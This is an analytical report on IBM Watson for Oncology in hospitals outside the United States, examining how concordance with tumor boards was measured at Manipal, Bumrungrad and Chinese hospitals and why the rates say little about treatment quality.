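# IBM Watson for Oncology outside the United States: hospital adoption and agreement with tumor boards

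## How Watson for Oncology worked and what concordance measured

Watson for Oncology was a program that IBM sold to hospitals to help doctors choose cancer treatments. Staff entered a patient's details, and the program returned a ranked list of treatments with supporting medical literature. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, trained it. IBM began selling it around 2014, and most of its customers were outside the United States.

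Many of those hospitals tested Watson in roughly the same way. They ran it on patients whose treatment their own doctors had already chosen, often at a tumor board (a meeting where a hospital's cancer specialists agree on each patient's treatment), and counted how often the two choices matched. The share of matches, called concordance, ranged from about a third at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen to over 90% for some cancers at Manipal Hospitals in India, including 93% for breast cancer and 96% for lung cancer. Both medical differences and differences in how matches were counted contributed to that gap.

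The program spread quickly at first. By August 2016, Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand had used it for about a year, six Indian hospitals had just started, and IBM planned to add 21 in China (Swetlitz, *Watson goes to Asia as hospitals use supercomputer for cancer treatment*, 2016). By September 2017, more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use it, only two of them American, according to an investigation that the health news site STAT published that month and Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought, and sometimes consulting costs as well. Mark Kris, Watson's lead trainer at Memorial Sloan Kettering, told Fortune that the center had a share of the revenue.

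In August 2018 IBM counted 230 hospitals and health organizations across all its cancer tools (Dworetzky, 2018, *IBM pushes back against Watson Health critics*). By then, more than a dozen partners and clients had halted or shrunk their projects. IBM's Watson Health division still paid for a test of Watson for Oncology, which Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues published in 2021 as *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*. IBM sold Watson Health in January 2022 (TechRadar, *IBM is retiring its Watson IoT cloud management platform*). The date of its last order for Watson for Oncology is less certain.

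### From patient record to ranked list

Using Watson began with entering the patient's data. Where a hospital had linked Watson to its electronic records, asking for advice took a few clicks, although a clinician still had to verify the data the software extracted. At other hospitals, staff typed in the data. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, STAT watched a nurse who spent about 90 minutes a week entering patient data and then clicked a button labeled "Ask Watson".

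Suwanvecho and colleagues report that the breast cancer module alone had 270 possible attributes, including family history, other illnesses, how well the patient was functioning, genetic results, tumor features, earlier treatment and the state of the major organs. The program used whichever attributes were relevant to the case. Hospitals running tests seem to have entered far fewer. Tupasela and Di Nucci (2020) report in *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system* that the Danish team entered 17 data points per patient and a South Korean team 13. A difference between two hospitals' results may therefore partly reflect how much data each one entered.

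Watson then sorted treatments into three color-coded classes: "recommended" (green), "for consideration" (amber), and "not recommended" (red). Each class could hold several treatments. IBM treated both green and amber options as acceptable, which greatly affects the concordance counts described below.

For each treatment, the doctor could open two tabs of literature. One held articles that Memorial Sloan Kettering doctors had picked to support the treatment, and the other held articles that the software had found for that clinical situation, according to a description by the ethicist Rosalind McDougall reproduced in *Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020). The doctor could also look up side effects. The doctor and the patient still chose the treatment.

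### Where the ranking came from

STAT found that the program's ranking came from the Memorial Sloan Kettering doctors, who told it which treatment suited which kind of patient. The program also searched the literature, but this supplied background and did not determine the ranking.

Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon at Pusan National University Hospital in South Korea, found that Watson suggested a taxane, a chemotherapy drug, for some patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. Kang normally used taxanes only when the cancer had spread there. The supporting study that Watson attached was about patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes, and the screen showed no explanation of why the drug suited Kang's patient.

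STAT's reporters also sat in on a training session for bladder cancer with five IBM engineers and three oncologists. The group had to decide what Watson should list for patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cures such patients. The alternative was another course of chemotherapy with radiation. The radiation oncologist, Marisa Kollmeier, pointed out that not every decision had a randomized trial to support it, and that without one it was hard to know whether an option belonged in green. They filled in the colors anyway, because the program required them. The work was slow, and MM&M, a trade magazine, put the first three years of the partnership at about 15,000 hours.

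Watson did not use patient outcomes to rank treatments. Kris told Swetlitz in 2016 that learning from outcomes was the "ultimate goal" and was years away. Di Nucci and colleagues instead write that Watson ranked options by statistics on disease-free survival, the time patients live without their cancer returning. STAT's account seems more reliable, because its reporters watched the training, and Suwanvecho and colleagues, whose work IBM funded, also describe a set of training cases as the program's "ground truth". Watson did show survival figures beside the treatments, which may explain the description in Di Nucci and colleagues.

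In 2017, the plan was to follow training sessions like the one on bladder cancer with real Memorial Sloan Kettering cases. A year later, the same two STAT reporters, Ross and Swetlitz, obtained internal IBM documents. *Uncovering the safety flaws in IBM's Watson supercomputer* reports that, contrary to what IBM executives had told the public, the trainers had used synthetic cases built from hypothetical scenarios. The documents also recorded inaccurate and unsafe treatment recommendations.

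IBM disputed that the system was biased. Deborah DiSanzo, who ran Watson Health, told STAT that "the sheer amount of data" removed any bias. That cannot be right if the data did not set the ranking, and IBM later said she had been speaking of Watson in general. The company also said that hospitals could adapt the program to local practice, drug supply and cost, and that it had gathered an international group of advisers. After STAT published its investigation, IBM put up a web page of rebuttals citing early concordance studies, testimonials and 14,000 patients served, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM publishes 'Get the Facts' webpage after STAT investigation*. By the summer of 2018, IBM was also citing 11 software releases in a year and new national guidelines for several cancers, in a statement carried by Healthcare Dive.

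The trainers, however, admitted the bias. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called it "a very unapologetic bias" and said it was based on the experience of treating a vast number of patients, which he considered the next best thing to randomized trials. He said the training followed good evidence where it existed, and that without such evidence, a doctor who rarely saw a given cancer was better off with the view of someone who saw it constantly.

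This defense is reasonable, at least for a doctor with no specialist nearby. It is weaker for a hospital with its own experienced oncologists, where patients may differ from those in New York and the health system may not pay for the same drugs. Researchers at one breast cancer conference in South Korea reported that national insurance did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended. Watson could also fall behind new research. Kris recalled a conference presentation that changed the treatment of metastatic lung cancer worldwide within a week, and said the program could not be updated that fast.

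A concordance study abroad compared local doctors' recommendations with those of the Memorial Sloan Kettering doctors who trained Watson, which may have been slightly out of date. Agreement varied even at Memorial Sloan Kettering. Swetlitz mentions two studies from a 2015 oncology meeting that compared Watson with the hospital's own doctors. Agreement was over 90% in one and 50% in the other.

### Strict and broad concordance

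Strict concordance counts a match only when the doctors' treatment is among those Watson marked "recommended". Broad concordance also accepts treatments marked "for consideration". Take ten invented patients whose tumor board has already chosen a treatment for each:

| Where the board's treatment stood in Watson's list | Patients | Strict match? | Broad match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended (green) | 4 | Yes | Yes |
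| For consideration (amber) | 5 | No | Yes |
| Not recommended (red), or absent | 1 | No | No |

For the same patients, doctors and software, strict concordance is 4 out of 10, or 40%, and broad concordance is 9 out of 10, or 90%. The first figure might lead a hospital to return the program, while the second would be useful for marketing it.

Both definitions are valid. Amber meant acceptable, so a doctor who chose an amber treatment did not disagree with Watson. But the broad rate rises with the length of the amber list, regardless of how good the ranking is, because a longer list is more likely to include the doctor's choice. Di Nucci and colleagues point out that two early studies, from India and Thailand, used the broad count and found concordance between 76% and 97.9%, depending on the cancer and how far it had spread.

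### Four ways to agree or disagree

Tupasela and Di Nucci raise a different objection to concordance, one that applies even when a hospital measures it carefully. They imagine four situations. In the first, Watson recommends the same treatment as the doctors, and it is the best one available. The patient does well, but the program has only confirmed what the doctors knew. In the second, the recommendations again match, but a better treatment exists. The match reassures the doctors in their mistake, and IBM's developers take it as a sign that the software works.

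In the other two situations, Watson and the doctors disagree. In one, Watson has the better treatment, and doctors who overrule it harm their patients. This is the case that would justify buying the program. In the other, the doctors have the better treatment, and following Watson does the harm. The board can't tell these situations apart when it meets, because nobody yet knows how the patient would fare on either treatment.

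A concordance rate adds the first two situations together and leaves the last two in the remainder. Some simple algebra shows how much this hides. Suppose Watson offers one treatment per patient and one treatment really is best. Let *a* be the share of patients for whom both sides pick the best treatment, *b* the share for whom both pick the same inferior one, *c* the share for whom only Watson is right and *d* the share for whom only the doctors are. (There is a fifth possibility, which Di Nucci and colleagues mention in their chapter: the two sides disagree and both are wrong.) Then

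- concordance = *a* + *b*
- Watson's success rate = *a* + *c*
- the doctors' success rate = *a* + *d*

With concordance at 90%, *a* could be 90% and *b* zero, or the other way round, so Watson might be finding the best treatment for every patient or for none.

The concordance rate does limit how far apart the two success rates can be. They differ by *c* − *d*, and that difference can't be larger than the share of cases in which Watson and the doctors disagree. At 90% concordance, Watson can be at most ten percentage points better or worse than the local doctors. At 33%, it could be up to 67 points better or worse, so the rate gives the hospital very little information about quality. The limit also applies only to how often each side is right, so even if they disagree in just one case in ten, that disagreement could be dangerous. The limit is less reliable under broad concordance, where Watson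 offers several treatments at once.

Di Nucci and colleagues distinguish two reasons for handing a task to a machine. One is to save time or money, which only requires the machine to do about as well as the people it relieves. High concordance is fair evidence that it does. The other is to get better decisions than people make alone. High concordance is not evidence of this, because a program that improves on its users' decisions must sometimes disagree with them.

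Concordance can also be high simply because doctors follow Watson's suggestions. At UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia, which had no cancer specialists, doctors did so nearly 100% of the time, a manager at its parent company told STAT. This may well have been good for the patients, but a concordance rate based on those decisions would measure only how often the doctors followed Watson.

### Why measure it at all

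For cancer treatment, there is often no correct answer to check Watson's recommendations against. A program that reads scans can be tested on cases where a later test has settled the diagnosis, but nobody can give the same patient two treatments and compare the results. Randomized trials come closest, but many patients' situations don't match any trial.

Concordance is comparatively easy to measure. A hospital needs only its old records and some staff time, and the study puts no patient at risk. If the rate is low for one cancer, the hospital can investigate and may find that a drug is unavailable, that the national guideline differs or that the software made an error. These problems are useful to know about before anyone relies on the program in a new country. *Artificial intelligence under scrutiny* (2025), a German review of how to test medical AI, warns that systems that do well in the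 laboratory can fail when they move to another hospital or country.

Such a check belongs early in an evaluation. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020) lay out phases modeled on drug testing: laboratory measures of accuracy, trials of usability and small controlled tests with doctors, large clinical trials of whether patients do better, and monitoring after release. They argue that the large trials should compare doctors who have the program with doctors who do not, since the program is not intended to work alone. All six authors worked for IBM, but a European research consortium proposed a similar order. Its paper, *A framework for validating AI in precision medicine* (2021), puts internal tests first and then a check of performance and safety on outside data, which it likens to the early phases of a drug trial.

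IBM made a more generous case for concordance when it was selling the product. In *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson* (2017), its deputy chief health officer, a cancer doctor, compared Watson to a colleague who gives a second opinion, and said that colleagues may give different but reasonable opinions. That is true, so a mismatch with a tumor board need not be an error, but a match is also not much of an achievement.

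IBM sold Watson for Oncology without first going on to the later phases of testing. Andrew Norden, who had just left the company as deputy health chief, told STAT that nobody had run a randomized trial of parachutes either. The comparison is weak because a cancer program's benefit, unlike a parachute's, is not obvious to an observer. Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor who had written a book on AI in health care, said IBM had a commercial reason not to run a trial, since hospitals were already buying the program and a finding of only marginal benefit would have been very bad news for the company. At that point the published research on Watson for Oncology consisted of conference abstracts, most of them about concordance. All but one came from a paying customer, had IBM staff among the authors, or both.

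## Manipal Hospitals in India: the 93% result and how it was reached

Manipal Hospitals, a private Indian network with its main cancer center in Bengaluru, was one of those paying customers. In December 2015 it announced that it would be the first in India to adopt Watson (*Manipal Hospitals to use IBM Watson technology*, The Cancer Letter, 2015). By July 2016, oncologists at six of its hospitals were using the program (*Manipal Hospitals announces national launch of IBM Watson for Oncology*, The Hans India, 2016). Manipal's former chief executive, Ajay Bakshi, told the Wall Street Journal that the price was several million dollars over five years (investigation reposted by Low, 2018, as *For IBM, the Right Watson Strategy Is Far From Elementary*).

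### The breast cancer study

In *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018) reported running 638 breast cancer cases through Watson in 2016. Manipal's tumor board had recommended treatment for the same cases between 2014 and 2016. S.P. Somashekhar chaired Manipal's cancer center. Three of the 11 authors, including Andrew Norden, worked for IBM's Watson Health division, and a fourth had retired from IBM's research arm.

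Two senior oncology fellows, doctors in advanced training, read the records, picked out the details Watson needed and typed them in. According to Healio's *IBM Watson for Oncology platform highly concordant with physician recommendations* (2016), they did not know what the board had discussed, so they could not bias the data toward its answer. But Enrico Coiera, a specialist in health informatics, pointed out in *Journal Review* (2018) that the researchers did not report whether both fellows would have entered the same patient in the same way. He also argued that the fellows may have done the harder part of the work by finding and interpreting the relevant facts, leaving Watson an easier sorting task.

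The study left out four types of breast cancer (colloid, adenoid cystic, tubular and secretory) because IBM had not trained Watson to treat them. These types are uncommon, so counting them as failures would probably have lowered the rate only a little. The 93% therefore does not cover all breast cancer, and the abstract does not mention the exclusion.

### From 46% to 93%

The study produced three concordance rates. The case numbers below follow from the percentages, so they are approximate.

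| When the board decided | What counted as a match | Rate | Cases out of 638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally, 2014–2016 | "Recommended" only (strict) | 46% | 293 |
| Originally, 2014–2016 | "Recommended" or "for consideration" (broad) | 73% | 466 |
| After a second look at disagreements, 2016 | "Recommended" or "for consideration" (broad) | 93% | 593 |

The amber options account for the rise from 46% to 73%. Coiera could not tell from the paper how many amber options Watson usually offered, and suggested reporting how far down the list the doctors' choice ranked.

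Agreement rose from 73% to 93% because the doctors changed some of their decisions. In 2016 the board reconsidered the roughly 172 cases in which its choice had differed from Watson's, and in about 127 of them it ended up with a treatment that Watson rated as acceptable. The second review made sense because, as Somashekhar and colleagues explained, some treatments and guidelines had not existed when the board first decided. A doctor in 2014 could not have prescribed a drug that regulators approved in 2015, so a mismatch of that kind would not reflect a difference of opinion.

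The board reconsidered only the disagreements, so the agreement rate could rise but not fall. Coiera objected that some of the 466 original agreements might also have changed, but the board did not review them.

Suppose a share *x* of the original agreements would have turned into disagreements on a second look. The final rate would then be

(466 × (1 − *x*) + 127) / 638

If none of the initial agreements had become disagreements in the second review, the final rate would be the published 93%. If 10% had, 419 would remain, and the final rate would be 546 out of 638, or about 86%. If 27% had, the rate would be 73%, the same as before the second review.

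The true share may well have been below 10%. Those older decisions matched Watson's 2016 recommendations, so they were not obviously out of date, at least by New York standards. But doctors do not always decide a hard case the same way twice, even when the evidence has not changed. Because the board reconsidered only the cases where it had disagreed with Watson, such changes of mind could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The 93% is therefore best read as a ceiling. Coiera wanted the board to reconsider every case, though even a random sample of the agreements would have given a rough correction.

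There is also some doubt about how independent the second review was. The researchers describe it as blinded, but they also said that Watson's recommendations often led the board to reconsider (Hagen, 2016, *IBM's Watson Achieves High Concordance in Tumor Board Test*). If the board reviewed only the disagreements again, any member who knew the design could guess that the original choice did not match Watson's advice.

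In *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*, IBM took the increase as proof that Watson had "stayed up-to-speed with the science". The doctors' newer decisions did move toward Watson's, which is some evidence for this, but it would be stronger evidence if the study could also have found decisions moving away from Watson's.

Martin, Ruta and colleagues made a similar one-way correction in a later test of Watson at Guy's Cancer Centre in London, but described it more openly. *Augmentation of a multidisciplinary team meeting with a clinical decision support system* compared Watson with a panel of four senior doctors on 213 patients with early breast cancer. The panel reviewed the disagreements, identified four differences between American and British practice, and counted the cases explained by those differences as matches. Agreement on the general plan (such as surgery or chemotherapy)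 rose from 85% to 92%, and agreement on the specific treatment from 70% to 89%. The researchers had not been able to retrain Watson, so they presented the higher figures as an estimate of what an adapted version might achieve.

### Age, stage and the 2016 figures

Watson's recommendations matched the Manipal board's less often for stage I and stage IV cancers than for stages II and III. Concordance was also significantly lower for older patients than for women under 45, except in the 55 to 64 age group. Coiera suggested that doctors may avoid aggressive treatment for older patients with other illnesses, and that Watson may not have accounted for this in the same way. Coiera cautioned against relying on these results because the researchers had not designed the study to test them and had few stage I cases.

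The stage results look quite different from the numbers Somashekhar announced in December 2016 at a breast cancer conference in San Antonio. The ASCO Post's *SABCS 2016* reported an overall agreement rate of 90%, with nearly 80% for cancer that had not spread to distant organs and 45% for cancer that had. Those three figures cannot describe the same comparison, because an overall rate cannot be higher than the rates in both of its parts.

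According to a fuller account in The Hospitalist, the lower figures came from the board's original decisions. Agreement was 79% in 514 nonmetastatic cases and 46% in 124 metastatic ones, or 73% overall. Only the 90% figure included the board's reconsidered decisions. Hagen reported that the board had changed 63% of the decisions it reconsidered, which is consistent with a rise from 73% to 90%. The 93% in the 2018 paper required about 19 more agreements, and neither the paper's abstract nor Coiera's review explains where they came from.

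In the 2016 announcement, concordance also differed widely by receptor status, meaning which of certain growth-related proteins the tumor carries. Concordance was 68% for triple-negative cancers, which lack HER2 and both hormone receptors, and 35% for metastatic cancers that lacked only HER2. Somashekhar said doctors have fewer treatments to choose from in triple-negative disease, so there is less room to disagree. But in 2018 Somashekhar and colleagues reported that receptor status did not affect concordance.

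The second look probably accounts for much of this change. Groups with more disagreements had more cases reconsidered, so their agreement rates had more room to rise, which tends to narrow the differences between groups. The metastatic cases show how large the effect could be. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled the Manipal study with two Chinese ones and counted 135 agreements among 165 stage IV breast cancers. If those 165 included all 124 of Manipal's metastatic cases, at least 94 of the 124 (76%) must have ended as agreements, up from 46%.

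Somashekhar said that for metastatic disease, Watson tended to recommend conservative treatment, while the doctors more often chose aggressive chemotherapy in the hope of a strong response. IBM said that "Watson wasn't wrong" and that the doctors had overridden it to suit individual patients. The study could not support either claim because, as Somashekhar told reporters, it had not tested whether Watson or the doctors were right, or why they differed.

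### Other cancers and a larger study

In June 2017 Manipal and IBM announced results for three more cancers, which Fierce Biotech reported along with studies from Thailand and South Korea. The 2017 case numbers come from Business Insider's *Here's how often IBM's Watson agrees with doctors*. In 2019 *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases*, by Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, covered patients the board had discussed between 2016 and 2018.

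| Cancer | Earlier result | 1,000-case study (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 93% of 638 (2018) | 92% of 620 |
| Lung | 96.4% of 112 (2017) | 89% of 130 |
| Colon | 81% of 126 (2017) | 81% of 126 |
| Rectal | 92.7% of 124 (2017) | 93% of 124 |

The colon and rectal rows are so alike that they probably describe the same patients. If the lung patients overlapped too, then Watson and the board agreed on only seven or eight of the 18 added cases, and the 96% rate was partly due to luck. The reported overall rate was 92%, but the rates for the four cancers average about 90%.

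The larger study also examined whether the board would change its decisions after seeing Watson's advice and supporting evidence. The board changed 136 of the 1,000 decisions, citing recent evidence for a newer treatment in 55% of those cases and a better personalized alternative in 30%.

This is more useful than a concordance rate because it shows that Watson affected what doctors did. It is hard to reconcile with the 92%, however, and the abstract doesn't make clear whether that figure was measured before or after the board changed its decisions. If the board agreed with Watson on 920 cases before seeing its advice, it disagreed on only 80, so at least 56 of the changes were to decisions that already matched Watson's advice. If the 92% includes the changes, the original agreement could have been as low as 78%.

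Somashekhar and colleagues called the changes a "13.6% incremental advantage". That is accurate only if every change was an improvement, and they reported no patient outcomes. In London, seeing Watson's advice changed one of 213 decisions for one pair of doctors and three for another. The London patients all had early breast cancer, which may have left less to reconsider, but the difference suggests Watson's influence depended heavily on who was using it and for which patients.

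*Abstract 4091*, a 2019 Manipal study of 42 women with early, hormone-sensitive breast cancer, compared the board's decisions and Watson's advice with the results of EndoPredict, a genomic test that estimates the risk of the cancer returning. The board chose chemotherapy for about 60% of the women, and Watson recommended it for 50%. The assessments conflicted in 11 cases. In eight of those, the board had chosen chemotherapy although the test put the woman at low risk. The board changed four of the 11 decisions after seeing both the test results and Watson's advice, so it is impossible to tell which of them led to the changes.

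### How Manipal used Watson, and when it stopped

Manipal's doctors first tried Watson on old cases and then consulted it on new patients, Somashekhar told the Indian magazine Open. By August 2016, Amit Rauthan, an oncologist in Bengaluru and one of the study's authors, had used it for about two dozen patients. It usually confirmed what he had already decided, according to Scientific American's *Can a Supercomputer Suggest the Best Cancer Treatment?* (2016).

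One exception was a 62-year-old man with stage II colon cancer. After his surgery, the Manipal doctors were leaning toward chemotherapy, but Watson advised against it, and they decided to monitor him with a scan every six months. According to Open's *Thank You Dr Watson*, Rauthan thought in hindsight that the doctors had been playing safe and that Memorial Sloan Kettering would not have given such a patient chemotherapy. Watson had in effect given them that hospital's opinion, and it may have spared the man an unpleasant treatment. How he fared afterward is unknown.

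Manipal also sold these opinions online for 9,500 rupees (about $140). A patient anywhere could upload medical records and receive a report of Watson's analysis, checked by Manipal's doctors, and an online consultation. About 120 people had done so by the time of Open's article. Patients who came to the hospital paid nothing extra.

By August 2018 the hospital was using Watson less. Somashekhar told the Wall Street Journal that doctors had at first consulted the program for every cancer patient, but after finding that it usually agreed with them, they used it only for difficult cases, roughly 30% of patients. Watson influenced care in 9% of those cases, or under 3% of all patients. IBM replied that the number of Manipal patients using Watson had held steady since January 2017. Both statements could be true if the hospital cut back before then or was seeing more patients.

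Manipal consulted Watson less often because of the high concordance that IBM advertised. A student essay on a Harvard site, *This hospital network in India has deployed IBM's Watson*, disagreed with this approach, arguing that India's scarce oncologists would save more time if Watson handled the routine cases. That would have meant trusting Watson without a doctor's check, which Manipal never proposed.

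Neither Manipal nor IBM seems to have announced when the hospital stopped using Watson. Manipal's last known studies of Watson date from 2019. A five-year contract from 2016 would have run out in about 2021, shortly before IBM sold Watson Health. Manipal therefore most likely stopped around 2021, but this is an inference from the contract.

### Comparisons with language models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 that compare tumor boards with large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, avoid some of Manipal's faults and repeat others. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, a board decided on 17 patients before seeing advice from two small models and could then revise its decisions, much as in Manipal's 1,000-case study. The paper reports how often each model's first choice matched the board's (35% and 41%), a stricter count than Manipal's headline figure.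 *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* judges both the model and the board against German national guidelines, which also shows where the board departed from them. But that study had only 30 cases, and others, such as *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors*, again use one hospital's old records and measure agreement without outcomes. Raw agreement can also overstate how well a program performs. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, models agreed with the board on about 60% to 70% of liver, pancreas and bile duct cancers, but the board had chosen chemotherapy in 77 of 107 cases, so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have matched that choice 72% of the time. *Assessment of Large Language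 Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* addresses this by also reporting weighted kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement expected by chance.

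## Bumrungrad in Thailand and the hospitals in China: tests beyond simple agreement

Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok began using Watson about a year before Manipal did, and its first results looked similar. IBM reported an overall concordance of 83% there. The doctors' choices matched Watson's in 76% of breast cancer cases, 78% of stomach, 89% of colorectal and 91% of lung, according to McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues (2019), in *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*.

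A 2017 follow-up expanded the sample to 590 cases and separated old cases from new ones. Overall agreement was about 80% in both groups, but the rates for individual cancers differed considerably between them. Agreement on rectal cancer was 94% among the old cases and 76% among the new ones, while for cervical cancer it was 56% and 78%. The 590 cases were spread across nine cancers, so chance may explain much of the differences.

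### The blinded review in Bangkok

Neither count could show who was right when Watson and the doctors disagreed. Suwanvecho and colleagues tried to find out with a blinded review, in which the judges did not know whether a treatment came from Watson or a doctor.

The researchers selected patients Bumrungrad's doctors had treated for breast, colon, lung or rectal cancer between January 2017 and July 2018. The doctors had chosen the treatments without seeing Watson's advice. A nurse later entered each case into Watson, an oncologist checked the entry, and research staff paired the treatment the patient had received with one that Watson marked "recommended". Because Watson sometimes recommended several treatments, there were 313 pairs for about 270 patients.

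The two treatments were identical in 166 pairs, and nobody reviewed those pairs further. For the other 147, staff hid the source of each treatment, shuffled the pairs and gave them to a panel of the hospital's own oncologists, who had between 10 and 45 years in practice. The panel agreed on a verdict for each pair.

| Verdict | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Identical (not reviewed) | 166 |
| Both acceptable, about equal | 21 |
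| Both acceptable, Watson's better | 18 |
| Both acceptable, doctors' better | 14 |
| Only Watson's unacceptable | 47 |
| Only the doctors' unacceptable | 19 |
| Both unacceptable | 28 |

The panel therefore found Watson's treatment unacceptable in 75 pairs (24%) and the doctors' in 47 (15%), including 28 pairs where it found both unacceptable. The abstract reports Watson's narrow 18–14 lead, which could easily be chance, but not this larger gap in the doctors' favor. The larger gap is much harder to attribute to chance, because when the panel rejected only one of the two treatments, it rejected Watson's 47 times out of 66.

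Most of the gap came from lung and colon cancer. The panel rejected 24 of Watson's 88 lung cancer treatments and nine of the doctors'. For colon cancer, it rejected 11 of Watson's 70 treatments and three of the doctors'. The results for breast cancer were closer, with the panel rejecting 36 of Watson's 126 treatments and 33 of the doctors'.

The 166 identical pairs amount to a strict concordance of 53%, far below the 83% that IBM advertised. Part of the difference may be because this study compared Watson with individual doctors' decisions. *A systematic review of concordance studies using Watson for Oncology*, by IBM staff Arriaga, Hekmat and colleagues, found that in the breast cancer studies Watson agreed more often with tumor boards than with individual doctors.

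Suwanvecho and colleagues also counted all 166 identical treatments as acceptable without showing them to the panel. Since the panel rejected both treatments in 28 of the pairs it saw, it would probably have rejected some of the identical ones too.

The patient's age often mattered. For a 75-year-old with stage IIB lung cancer, Watson recommended cisplatin and etoposide alongside radiation, which the panel found too toxic at that age. The doctors had used paclitaxel with carboplatin, a drug related to cisplatin. Cost could count against Watson, but in a case of stage IV lung cancer, the panel preferred Watson's alectinib to the doctors' crizotinib because alectinib was more affordable.

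The panel judged a treatment acceptable if it complied with Bumrungrad's practice. This gave the hospital's doctors an advantage, because the panel could reject a Watson recommendation simply for following New York's practice. The panel may also have recognized colleagues' habits despite the blinding. Other design choices favored Watson. The study included only cases in which Watson's options were available in Thailand, which removed a common reason for rejecting them. The study also left out cases in which several of Watson's recommended treatments differed from the doctors' choice.

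The panel met in 2019 to judge decisions that doctors had made in 2017 and 2018. Changes in hospital practice in between may partly explain why the panel sometimes rejected both treatments. In one case of stage III rectal cancer, it called both out of date. IBM paid for the study, though the result was not favorable to Watson.

Suwanvecho and colleagues concluded that in many cases Watson performed at the level of the hospital's experienced panel. But the panel never proposed treatments of its own, so the study could only compare Watson with the treating doctors, and Watson did somewhat worse than they did by the panel's standard.

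### Watson in Chinese hospitals

Watson reached China in March 2017. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) report in *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* that by 2018 more than 70 medical institutions there were using it, and it had served more than 10,000 patients. The researchers hoped it would ease the load on overworked doctors. They also thought patients who suspected their doctors of overtreatment might trust a program that did not profit from prescriptions.

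Some hospitals got Watson through Chinese companies. Hangzhou CognitiveCare supplied it to Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai. Staff of another company, Qingdao Baheal Intelligent Technology, co-wrote a study from a Beijing hospital with IBM employees and that hospital's doctors.

The Chinese studies mostly measured agreement, as Manipal had, but several of them examined the mismatches more closely.

| Cancer and place | Patients | Strict | Broad | Main reasons given for mismatches |
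|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung, Changsha | 149 | 42.3% | 65.8% | Chemotherapy and radiation in turn, not together; Chinese drugs missing from Watson |
| Breast (chemotherapy only), Nanjing | 1,301 | 25.1% | 69.4% | Local drug combinations missing; different rules for using chemotherapy |
| Stomach, Qingdao | 235 | 43.0% | 54.5% | Local drug combination missing; cost and drug approval |
| Cervical, China | 246 | 41.5% | 72.8% | — |
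| Colorectal, Shanghai | 250 | — | 91% | Local treatments missing; caution with patients over 80 |

The cervical cancer figures come from *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* (Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues, 2023), a review of 31 studies of Watson and similar programs.

In Changsha, 34 of the 51 mismatches were cases where the doctors gave chemotherapy and radiation one after the other, while Watson recommended giving them together. Liu and colleagues said that Chinese patients are usually physically weaker and often cannot tolerate both at once, but their study did not test this explanation. Another seven mismatches involved icotinib and Endostar, two drugs developed in China. If Watson had listed sequential treatment and these two drugs as options, agreement would have been 93%.

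The Changsha tumor board also re-examined the cases where it disagreed with Watson but, unlike Manipal's, changed none of its decisions. The Changsha patients had all entered the hospital in the last four months of 2017, so their doctors had few newer treatments to catch up with. The doctors also seem to have had settled reasons for treating patients differently from doctors in New York.

Missing drugs also reduced agreement elsewhere. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020) found in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* that 55 of the 107 mismatches in stomach cancer came from one combination, S-1 plus oxaliplatin, that Watson did not offer. Adding it would have raised agreement from 54.5% to 77.9%. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports 73.3% agreement on advanced lung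 cancer at Xuanwu Hospital in Beijing, where icotinib was again one of the drugs at issue.

*Concordance assessment of Watson for Oncology in breast cancer chemotherapy* (Pan et al., 2019) reports that Watson often recommended CMF, a three-drug combination from the 1970s that the Nanjing hospital had not used for years. Watson never recommended two combinations that the hospital had commonly used until 2017. Watson and the doctors also disagreed about another 89 women, who received no chemotherapy although Watson recommended it. Nearly all of them had hormone-sensitive cancers, for which the doctors expected little benefit from chemotherapy. Agreement was 97% for chemotherapy before surgery but 65% for chemotherapy after it, and most matches were with amber options.

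Gene variants had mixed effects on agreement. In the study by Liu and colleagues, mutations in EGFR, a growth-related gene altered far more often in Chinese lung cancers than in Western ones, had no measurable effect. The test was weak because 97 of the 149 patients had no recorded EGFR result. In Qingdao, agreement was 39% for HER2-positive stomach cancers and 56% for the rest, though only 23 patients were HER2-positive. The Beijing study with IBM and Baheal staff, *Can AI technology augment tumor board treatment decisions*, covered 229 patients with stage II colon cancer. Chen, Sun and colleagues found 89% agreement overall but only 71% for tumors with microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair.

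Cost came up repeatedly as a reason for disagreement with Watson. McNamara and colleagues mention Chinese research that found economic constraints to be the main reason. Zhou and colleagues give the example of trastuzumab, which Watson recommended for HER2-positive breast cancer. The drug's price often forced Chinese patients to start with chemotherapy instead.

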